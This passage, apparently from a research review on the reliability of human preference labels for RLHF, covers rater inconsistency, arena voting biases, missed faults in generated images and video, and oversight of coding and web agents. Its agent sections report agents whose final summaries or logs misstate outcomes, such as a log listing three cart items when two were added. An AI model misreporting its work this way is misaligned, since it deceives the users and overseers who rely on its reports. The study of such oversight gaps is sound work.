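A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1. Raters with lower ratios gave higher harm scores, and the half below the median averaged 13.19 points more than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points, half of that gap. Ghafouri and colleagues instead report the full gap, over 13 points, as the shift from filtering.

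They also simulated small panels, drawing five raters at a time and labelling a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% may be the sum of the two, since 28 flips would be 18.7% of 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of the labels. Some borderline labels would flip with any change of panel, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves of the raters would show how many of the flips are due to inconsistency.

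The less consistent raters are also more lenient, which matters for training because their ratings differ systematically rather than at random. The stricter raters aren't necessarily right, though. A rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will also have a high ratio, and a person can apply a misunderstanding consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

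### Ratings and the rater's state

Raters' preferences might also change as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who rate under sustained stress or keep reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and put off practical advice. If such raters work for the same contractor on the same schedule, many of them may shift in the same direction.

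In their model, if a fraction f of ratings comes from people in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the validating answer. Adding more raters from the same workforce doesn't change this shift.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data on raters, and their paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot. The most direct prediction is that the more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation. Testing it requires records that only developers and their contractors hold. The other predictions are about the outputs of finished models. One is that unusual warmth will appear mainly in replies to people in distress.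 Finding this pattern would be weak evidence about raters, because developers may train models to respond this way on purpose.

The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little is public about the working conditions of people who compare chatbot answers. Even if their labels drifted during a shift, that alone wouldn't show whether tired raters preferred different answers or had read less of each one.

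### Length, formatting and citations in public votes

The largest public collections of preferences come from chatbot arenas, websites where a user enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Its Bradley-Terry model accounted for both differences in presentation and which of 116 chatbots had written each answer.

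The table gives the change in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. The last column converts this into that answer's chance of winning if the two would otherwise be evenly matched.

| Feature | Change in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
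| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Each effect is small in a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the rankings. The estimates for individual features are less certain than the overall pattern, because long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. When the statistical model included formatting but not length, the estimated effect of bold text was nearly twice as large.

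Voters may be choosing well-presented answers because they wrongly think them better, or because good presentation is part of a good answer. Length was much more strongly associated with winning among short answers than among long ones, as one would expect if extra words often add something useful to a brief reply. Removing the influence of presentation also didn't bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, though it should have if presentation were only a distraction. Across 38 models, the original ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capability tests, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The drop after adjusting for formatting is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the original ranking is better.

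The votes also don't record how carefully anyone read. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper describing the arena's data, warns that some users may not read both answers before voting, or may rely on length, tone or formatting. The association between bold text and winning was weaker after several turns of conversation (+3.1%) than after one (+15.8%). Users who stay longer may pay more attention to content, but they chose to stay and may differ from other users in other ways.

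Citations provide better evidence of mistaken beliefs, because researchers can check whether a cited page supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Voters favoured longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to compare claims with the pages cited for them. In their statistical model of the votes, the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were almost the same, at 0.285 and 0.273.

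This pattern would appear if voters assumed, without opening a citation, that it supported the claim, or if they just liked having links to follow. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, and they didn't ask voters what they thought the cited pages said.

*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers voting on answers about scientific literature, by contrast, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Its coefficient for length was 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's 0.334. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, accounting for the content of the answers as well as the models, and found no significant effect of length. Each standard deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase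 in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8.

Length also made almost no difference in *SocialArena* (2026), a comparison of chatbots in role-playing conversations, where the longer text won 51% of the time. The texts were short, and raters worked from detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. Expert voters, short texts and detailed criteria could each weaken the preference for longer text, but these datasets differ in too many ways to show which of these factors did.

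## Experiments on judging generated images

Recordings of reading show where a rater stopped, but not what they thought the rest of the answer contained. With images, a researcher can put a change in a known place, track whether a person's eyes reach it, and then ask about it. In most of these experiments, people judge whether an image is real or edited. Preference raters instead judge which of two images is better, so the results apply to them only partly.

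### Looking at an edit without recognising it

Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, showed 60 everyday images to 59 people online. Each participant saw one of five versions of every image, either the original or one of four with an object replaced by software. The edits were small (5–10% of the image) or large (25–40%), and plausible or implausible. In a picture of a dog and a bed, for example, the small edits replaced the dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large edits replaced the bed with an ottoman or a surfboard. An AI model screened the edits for visible rendering flaws, so that people would notice an implausible object because it was out of place and not because it was badly drawn. Participants judged whether AI had modified each image, while software estimated their gaze from a webcam.

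Participants looked at the edited region in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials that contained an edit, or 81%. Deng doesn't state how often they failed to recognise an edit they had looked at, but the trial counts imply a rate between 39% and 62%. Participants answered correctly in 841 of these trials. The rate is 39% if they looked at the edit in all 841, and 62% if they guessed right in every trial where they never looked at it. The lower figure is probably closer, since people who hadn't looked at an edit had little reason to report one.

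Deng explains the misses with a two-stage account from research on visual search. An edit must first attract the viewer's gaze, which depended mainly on the edit's size. Participants spent about 60% of their viewing time on large edits and 16% on small ones. The viewer must then recognise that something is wrong, which depended mainly on the edit's plausibility. The odds of a correct answer were roughly twice as high for implausible edits as for plausible ones, although implausible edits attracted no more attention.

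The effect of size is partly due to chance, because even someone looking around at random will often look at a region that fills a third of the picture. Relative to their area, small edits drew more attention than large ones. Webcam tracking is also imprecise, so some looks recorded as being on small edits probably landed beside them.

A bigger problem for applying the result to raters is that the miss rate overstates how often people form a wrong idea of what an image shows. Someone who looks at the cat and calls the picture unedited has seen its contents correctly and is wrong only about how the cat got there. The toaster is closer to a fault that a rater should catch, but a viewer might see it clearly and assume that somebody had left it on the floor.

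In another respect, the experiment may have been too easy. In *AGIDefect-4K* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators outlined the faults in 3,000 defective AI-generated images. More than 85% of the outlined regions covered less than 5% of the image, making them smaller than Deng's smallest edits. With faults that small, more of the failures should occur at the first stage, before the viewer has looked at the fault.

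### How display time affects accuracy

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, tested the effect of viewing time on a public website where people guessed whether images were real. In the main phase, 37,568 participants judged 149 photographs and 450 AI-generated images, chosen for their realism from more than 3,000. Starting with each participant's sixth image, the site set the display time at random.

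Participants identified 72% of AI-generated images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Removing the time limit brought no further gain. Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds and then levelled off, so a growing readiness to answer "AI" doesn't fully explain the early improvement. Accuracy changed far more than average on some images. For one of them, the share of participants who identified it correctly rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty.

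The researchers also labelled the faults in the 218 images that participants had identified less than 80% of the time. An image could have several kinds of fault.

| Type of fault | Example | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds | Improvement from 1 second to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | A hand with extra fingers | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | Waxy, plastic-looking skin | 60% | 63% | 11% |
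| Functional | A guitar with slack strings | 55% | 60% | 18% |

Kamali and colleagues don't say whether the improvements are in percentage points. If they are, functional faults went from the hardest to slightly easier than the others. If they are relative gains, functional faults became nearly as easy as the others.

Viewers need more time to spot functional faults because these often lie away from the main subject and because recognising them takes some knowledge of the object. One image with no obvious fault in the person showed a lopsided tennis racket with loose strings, and participants identified the image correctly only 54% of the time. To use that clue, a viewer has to look past the player and know that racket strings should be taut. In Deng's terms, a functional fault can delay both stages.

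Participants' comments fit this explanation. About 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional faults, although the researchers found functional faults in 59% of the harder images and anatomical ones in 51%. The comparison is loose because the comments also covered easier images, where a mangled hand may have made the answer obvious.

These percentages don't measure how often participants found faults. A participant could answer "AI" because of the image's general look without noticing the slack strings, or notice them and still think the photograph was real. The images also date from 2024, and images from newer generators may contain fewer clues.

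In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged whether pictures of men and women were real or made by the image generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, little better than chance, and took 7.3 seconds per image on average. Slower answers were more accurate, but participants set their own pace, so this is weaker evidence about viewing time than Kamali and colleagues' random assignment.

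Pavão generated several versions of each AI image and kept the most convincing, so the paper's title is too sweeping. This kind of selection has a large effect. Kamali and colleagues' hand-picked images were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the unselected images they made from the same prompts. Viewers may also score near chance either because they missed visible faults or because the images had none. A rater who mistakes a flawless generated portrait for a photograph is wrong about its origin but has not misjudged its quality.

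### Choosing the better image

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they compared AI-generated images. Each person saw 60 pairs, with the prompt displayed, and picked the image they preferred from each. They were given no time limit or criteria.

The preference raters took 11 seconds on average but looked at the chosen image for only 2.3 seconds and the rejected one for 2.1, spending some of the remaining time on the prompt. Kamali and colleagues' participants missed many faults after one second that they would catch with a longer look, and did only modestly better after five. If the two measures are comparable, preference raters may often choose before they could have noticed a functional fault. The comparison is rough, however, because the raters went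 back to each image about three times and could have looked for longer.

The experiment can't show how many faults people missed, because the researchers had removed pairs with severe artefacts and did not analyse which parts of an image people looked at. *CSFlow* (2026) describes a similar filter. Participants first marked images with large errors, and the researchers then collected preferences only for pairs in which both images had passed. This makes sense for comparing the appearance of images without large errors, but it removes the cases that would show whether raters prefer an attractive image with such an error to a plainer one without.

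Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, compared overall choices with judgements of separate attributes. More than 40 AI researchers judged pairs of images from 14 open models. For each pair, one rater chose the better image overall and on each of aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, style, the presence of the requested objects, and composition (whether the image followed the prompt on matters such as position and direction).

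Raters' overall choices correlated strongly with aesthetics, the correct placement of objects and every other attribute except the presence of the requested objects. That correlation was much weaker, so the results for fit to the prompt were mixed.

The same person made all seven judgements about a pair, so a general liking for one image may have influenced their judgements of the individual attributes. A strong correlation between anatomy and overall preference also doesn't show that raters notice the faults that are there. A rater who overlooks a sixth finger will rate the image too highly on anatomy and may also rate it too highly overall, so the two judgements will still agree.

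People report many anatomical faults in generated images when asked about them directly. In *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), eleven raters answered yes or no to whether images of people contained anatomical faults. They found faults in 45.2% of images from the generator FLUX and 97.5% of those from the older SDXL. Such direct judgments can still be wrong. In a separate test by Parthasarathy and colleagues, a human evaluator sorted computer-rendered bodies into normal and distorted ones with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Neither experiment asked people for a general preference on the same images before drawing their attention to anatomy, so neither shows how many faults an ordinary preference rater overlooks.

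People also tolerate faults they know about. Sheng and colleagues' annotators gave each defective image an overall quality score while outlining and describing its faults. Flawless images scored higher on average, but the two ranges overlapped, so some defective images got high scores from annotators who had noticed their faults. Images with faults in bodies and faces scored lowest. An ordinary rater who gives a high score to an image with a distorted chair leg may have missed the distortion or may not have minded it.

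Instructions can separate these cases. Raters for *ImageReward* (2023), an early dataset and reward model for images, scored each image on fidelity and fit to the prompt, and flagged problems such as malformed bodies, before ranking the images. Raters for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) had a more open task, ranking images by preference with no fixed standard for a correct answer. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that letting raters mark faulty areas with a brush also reduces disagreement about artefacts.

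### Judging video

A fault in a video may last less than a second while something more interesting happens elsewhere on the screen. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the gaze of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them generated. Participants first watched 20 clips to describe what happened, then another 20 to judge whether each was real.

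In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a stick on a nearby apparatus turns into two. People asked to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the sticks. This is a single example, and the description task always came first, but it suggests that raters asked which video is better, with no mention of faults, may also focus on the balloon.

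Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, came closer to measuring missed faults, because they knew which clips had them. They mixed real videos with generated ones that they had selected for clear physical glitches, and asked 16 untrained viewers whether each clip looked physically realistic. Their measure was

J = share of real clips judged realistic − share of faulty clips judged realistic

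J would be 100% if viewers accepted every real clip and rejected every faulty one, and zero if they accepted both kinds equally often. Across five video generators, J ranged from 25% to 37% for scenes filmed from outside the action and from 48% to 62% for scenes from the actor's own point of view. If viewers accepted 90% of the real clips, for example, they would have accepted 53% to 65% of the faulty clips filmed from outside and 28% to 42% of the faulty first-person clips.

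Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people reliably detect physical glitches. That is fair relative to the AI judges they tested, the best of which reached 19% and 10%, but people could still have missed many glitches. The instruction to call a clip realistic unless viewers saw a clear glitch probably caused some of these misses. In a separate part of the project, trained annotators with science or engineering degrees, who could replay clips in slow motion, found at least one glitch in 83% of the generated outside views and 94% of the first-person ones.

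Preferences for video also depend on which quality raters are asked about. *Proprio* (2026) describes a method for making generated videos more physically plausible. When the two videos being compared started from the same image, people preferred Proprio's version for plausibility in 68% of comparisons, but most had no preference on visual quality. A single question about which video was better would have mixed these two judgments.

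Even when raters answer a separate question about physics, their ratings measure only how plausible a clip looks. *Phase-aware video generation for physics-grounded dynamics and interactions* (2026) makes this point about its own ratings, which it distinguishes from "physical ground truth". Its participants chose among eleven looping two-second clips of the same scene.

### Whether an unnoticed fault matters

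All this assumes that a missed fault is a loss, which is open to question. Many pictures exist only to be looked at. If nobody who sees a poster notices that a background figure has six fingers, it is hard to say who is worse off. On this view, the outcome of generating a picture is the viewer's experience of it, so the rater's reconstructed picture is the outcome itself and can't misrepresent it. Penalising faults that viewers don't notice would then waste effort that could go into making better-looking pictures.

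Some engineers already design on this principle. *Foveated Diffusion* (2026) describes a way to save computation by generating fine detail only where the viewer is looking. In its user study, participants fixed their gaze on a dot and then saw each image briefly, so they could see little of its edges. If a display can predict where the viewer will look, leaving out the other detail takes nothing away from what the viewer sees.

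The argument also undermines the method of revealing an error and asking for a new rating, which works well for false statements in text. Pointing out a sixth finger changes what the viewer sees in the picture from then on. A lower second rating may show only that the fault bothers viewers once they know about it, which is consistent with the argument.

The argument seems essentially right to me for a decorative picture that people glance at once. But it holds only if nobody who sees the picture will notice the fault, and the judgments of a few raters are weak evidence of that.

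Suppose a generated image has a flaw that one viewer in fifty would spot. Three raters will all miss it 94% of the time, but if 100,000 people see the image in an advertisement, about 2,000 will notice the flaw.

The argument is weaker when people use a picture to learn about something else. A shopper, for example, relies on a product image to find out what will arrive. If the image shows a socket that the product lacks, the shopper is misled because the picture looks right. Even people trained to find faults in such images can find it hard to agree on them. *Cost Savings from Automatic Quality Assessment of Generated Images* (2025) reports this difficulty with 8,304 product images with generated backgrounds, although most of the faults were background distortions, which are less likely to mislead a buyer.

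A circuit diagram is a clearer case. If a generated diagram shows a wire ending at the wrong terminal, a reader who doesn't notice will build the circuit that way, so the failure to notice causes the harm. The error is small and takes knowledge to recognise, much like Kamali and colleagues' functional faults, so someone making a quick preference judgement would probably miss it. This is an extrapolation, since their images showed people, not diagrams.

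Even when a picture is only meant to be looked at, the rater and the eventual viewer see it under different conditions if it is later enlarged for printing. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) notes that enlarging an image makes its artefacts easier to see, and that experimenters normally ask participants not to zoom in. A rater who follows such instructions may approve a picture whose faults become obvious in a large print.

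How much image size affects ratings depends on the fault. In *KonX* (Wiedemann, Hosu and colleagues, 2022), 18 photography and design professionals rated 420 photographs at three sizes. The rank correlation between ratings was 0.97 when one version was twice as wide as the other and 0.93 when it was four times as wide. Size therefore changed the ranking only a little, and some of that change was presumably ordinary inconsistency between ratings. But these photographs had flaws such as blur and compression, and the result may not hold for a malformed hand that is only a few pixels wide in a thumbnail.

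Repeated viewing can expose a fault in the same way. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues showed people each five-second clip twice before asking whether it was real. On the first viewing, people mostly looked at whatever stood out, such as the stream of juice from a drinks dispenser. On the second, they looked more at the liquid level, which stayed the same while the juice poured. The change in gaze was modest across all the clips. It also occurred with real clips, so it may be partly because people had already seen the main event. Participants were also looking for signs of AI, and the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds, because they gave no judgement after the first viewing. Still, someone who buys a film or hangs a picture at home will see it many more times than a rater does.

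Some generated videos have no human audience. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use video generators as simulators, including for robots, and that simulations need to do more than look plausible. A robot that learns to pour from clips in which the glass never fills could learn to keep pouring, even if raters found the clips convincing.

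## Experiments on judging the work of AI agents

An AI agent works through many steps, such as opening web pages, running commands and editing files. A rater can take in a picture at a glance and replay a five-second video, but an agent may work for hours, mostly while nobody is watching. The rater then often starts from a summary that the agent wrote. The rater sees a small part of the outcome, and the agent itself produced some of what the rater sees.

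In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about how they check its output. One would give an agent a prompt, do something else and come back to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some deliberately checked little when a task was unimportant, since they were delegating it to save time. Others realised they had barely checked only after something turned out to be wrong.

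Agents' own reports can also mislead. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. It identifies two kinds of case in which agents lost performance, called information loss and action loss. The agent's final reply was inconsistent with the outcome in 45% of the information-loss cases and 26% of the action-loss cases. The simulated users often believed that failed tasks were complete. These percentages cover only cases where something had gone wrong, so they don't give a rate for agent work in general. Real people may also be easier or harder to mislead than simulated ones.

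### Silent defects in code

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each person had six short tasks, such as adding up a member's charges or merging overlapping class times. A coding agent wrote its solution directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

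There were two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible failure for the third. A silent defect is a fault that gives no visible sign of failure, so the faulty code passed the checks. With a visible failure, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's total. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

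Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed the others despite checking a good deal.

| How far the participant got | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
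| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Generic checks included asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant said of the tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." This is close to filling in, because the tests covered part of the program's behaviour and the participant assumed the rest was sound.

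All the code was in the editor throughout, so participants could have found every defect by reading it, unlike a rater whose log has missing lines. They lacked evidence of how the code behaved in the cases that mattered. A test that displayed this behaviour would probably have helped the people in the first three rows of the table. It would have been less helpful to the five who had such evidence on the screen and misinterpreted it.

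### Confidence, time and experience

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 to 34 of the 43 solutions (79%) with unresolved silent defects. This is better evidence of a false belief than acceptance alone, because a person can accept a solution while doubting it. The ratings are coarse, though, and a 4 leaves some room for doubt.

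Participants' confidence also differed little between good and bad work. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Nine of 12 people resolved the billing defect, and confidence on that task averaged 4.50. Only one of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking, yet confidence on that task still averaged 4.08.

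Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Those who caught a defect also had to fix it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed defects. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. They may have checked more carefully when they resolved the defect, or finding it may have made them feel thorough.

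Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. For developers hiring raters, this suggests that expertise in the task matters more than familiarity with agents.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, so many learned that they had missed something. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (91% of tasks, compared with 92% in the first), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, which also fits the prediction from research on reading that people check more literally after finding errors.

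### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful on the next task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that people check more closely for a short time after a failure and that a single success can undo this.

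The researchers call the evidence suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Another reason for caution is that participants resolved 39% of silent defects before any visible failure in the round. If the extra care had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. A change in care could explain the fall to 9% only if a success after a failure left people less careful than they were at the start. The fall could also be due to chance. The difference between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment can't make up for having so few people.

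The experiment used short tasks and planted defects, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Programmers working on their own product might check more. They would also have far more code to check, and no one would have limited how many places could contain a defect.

### Shopping carts and aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of agents that use the web. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an interface that displays an agent's plan, a written log of its actions, screenshots and a final answer. Participants ran three tasks at once, since people often do other things while an agent works. The later studies tested other ways of displaying the agent's work.

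One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

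The figure of ten out of 12 measures how often the person and the agent together got the task wrong, not how often a person believed a wrong answer, since some participants noticed a problem but couldn't fix it. The correct answer was also partly a matter of choice, because ticket prices varied by day. The three people who noticed this each wanted to use a different figure: the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

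A simpler task, adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, went wrong in one of nine attempts. That participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant's picture of the outcome matched the log they had observed, not the actual cart. This is a single case, but an unusually clear one because the researchers could see the log, the cart and what the participant believed.

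Some participants noticed a problem with the agent's work and accepted it anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and thought that was probably good enough.

### From accepting work to labelling it

Both experiments measured whether people accepted work they had requested, and neither collected preference pairs or trained a model on the results. People who label agent work for training usually judge finished trajectories, and they could be less careful because they don't have to use the work. But a rater who sees two attempts side by side might find a defect by noticing how the two differ, an advantage the programmers didn't have.

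A missed defect also affects a comparison differently from a decision to accept or reject a single program. Suppose raters compare a correct program with one that has a silent defect, and that they spot the defect 39% of the time and then always choose the correct program. If those who miss it choose at random, the correct program still wins about 70% of comparisons. The reward model then ranks the two programs in the right order but underestimates the difference. If the defective program looks better, perhaps because it is shorter, and raters who miss the defect choose it 80% of the time, the correct program wins only about 51% of comparisons, and the reward model rates the two as almost equally good.

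Researchers collect people's preferences over agents' trajectories. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people with programming skills each evaluated agents' responses in ten situations where an agent had already done harm on a computer, for example by sending a spam email. Such ratings show which response people prefer, but to learn what raters overlook, researchers would also need to know which trajectories contained hidden faults.

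Users' acceptance of an agent's work can also become a training signal without anyone labelling it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses to the model's work. Software converts these responses into rewards, and the company can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In one test, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. If rewards depend on measures like these, code with a defect gets the same reward as correct code until someone notices the defect.

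Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose bad behaviour better than a simulated test does, because they are trying to get things done and are less forgiving. This is plausible when code visibly fails, but even a demanding user won't complain about a defect they haven't noticed. At the time of the post, users typically responded within an hour of an edit, so a hidden fault had little time to cause trouble before they responded.

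Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer between check-ins. They think feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. The coding experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will be clearer. Its participants had a complete program to judge and still missed most of the silent defects, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to introduce them.

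### Judging the reward in a clip or the quality of the decisions

Studies of preferences between trajectories collect the kind of label that RLHF uses, mostly with simple simulated vehicles. Some researchers study what people are judging when they choose between two clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge the total reward in each clip, known as the partial return.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a problem with assuming that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends before it hits. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer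 the other car's driving.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

V is the highest total reward the agent could still earn from a given position. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of zero. The Bradley-Terry rule now uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in return, with lower regret preferred.

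Suppose each move earns a reward of −1 and a van starts five moves from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip, the van moves two squares closer. It earns −2, and V(end) is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In a second clip, it moves two squares away. It also earns −2, but V(end) is −7, so its regret is 4. A rater who judged partial return would choose each clip half the time. With β = 1, a rater who judged regret would choose the first clip 98% of the time.

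To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid on a screen. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared short clips in pairs and chose the one they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

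Regret predicted the choices better. Its average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing. The advantage is real but small, and neither model predicts individual choices well. Knox and colleagues also compared pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, and found that participants still tended to prefer the van whose prospects had improved more during the clip.

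If raters judge decisions, they have to imagine how the trajectory would continue and what else the agent could have done, neither of which is in the clip. Knox and colleagues' formula uses the correct values for both, and their participants had practised driving the van and knew the rewards. A person rating a software agent may have no such training and has to guess what a half-finished change to a program will lead to.

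*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a rater as valuing a clip at the reward earned during it plus V(end), where V can be the rater's own estimate of what will follow. Two raters who want the same thing can then disagree about a clip of a speeding car because only one expects it to brake in time. At least one of them is wrong about the outcome, even though both perceived the clip correctly.

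*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines how a learning system can go wrong by mistaking a judgement about decisions for a judgement about reward. In the illustrative van task, such a system would infer that moving towards the goal earns more reward than moving away, although every move carries the same penalty.

Several of the same researchers later tested whether they could change which standard people apply. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret (about 40 people per group) and trained others to calculate one of these quantities (ten per group). Both methods moved choices significantly towards the intended standard. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted people towards partial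 return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on the same kind of map. Each of these groups had only nine people.

Untrained participants were already closer to judging decisions. Even after the researchers trained participants to use partial return, their choices in a new setting fitted partial return less well than untrained participants' choices fitted regret. The same pair of clips can therefore get different labels depending on the instructions, even when all raters see the clips correctly and want the same result. This matters more as developers train agents on longer tasks than it does for chatbots, where raters usually judge a single answer and the two models largely coincide.

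### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret also depends on how well the agent will act after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues assume that raters imagine perfect behaviour from then on. Dandekar and colleagues proposed that raters use their own beliefs about the agent's ability, and tested the effect of those beliefs with a simulated self-driving car.

One group of participants watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws and safely overtook a slower vehicle. A second group saw it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other, driving legally in both. The faster driving saved time but would be riskier if the car later failed to reproduce it perfectly.

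People who watched the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who watched the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

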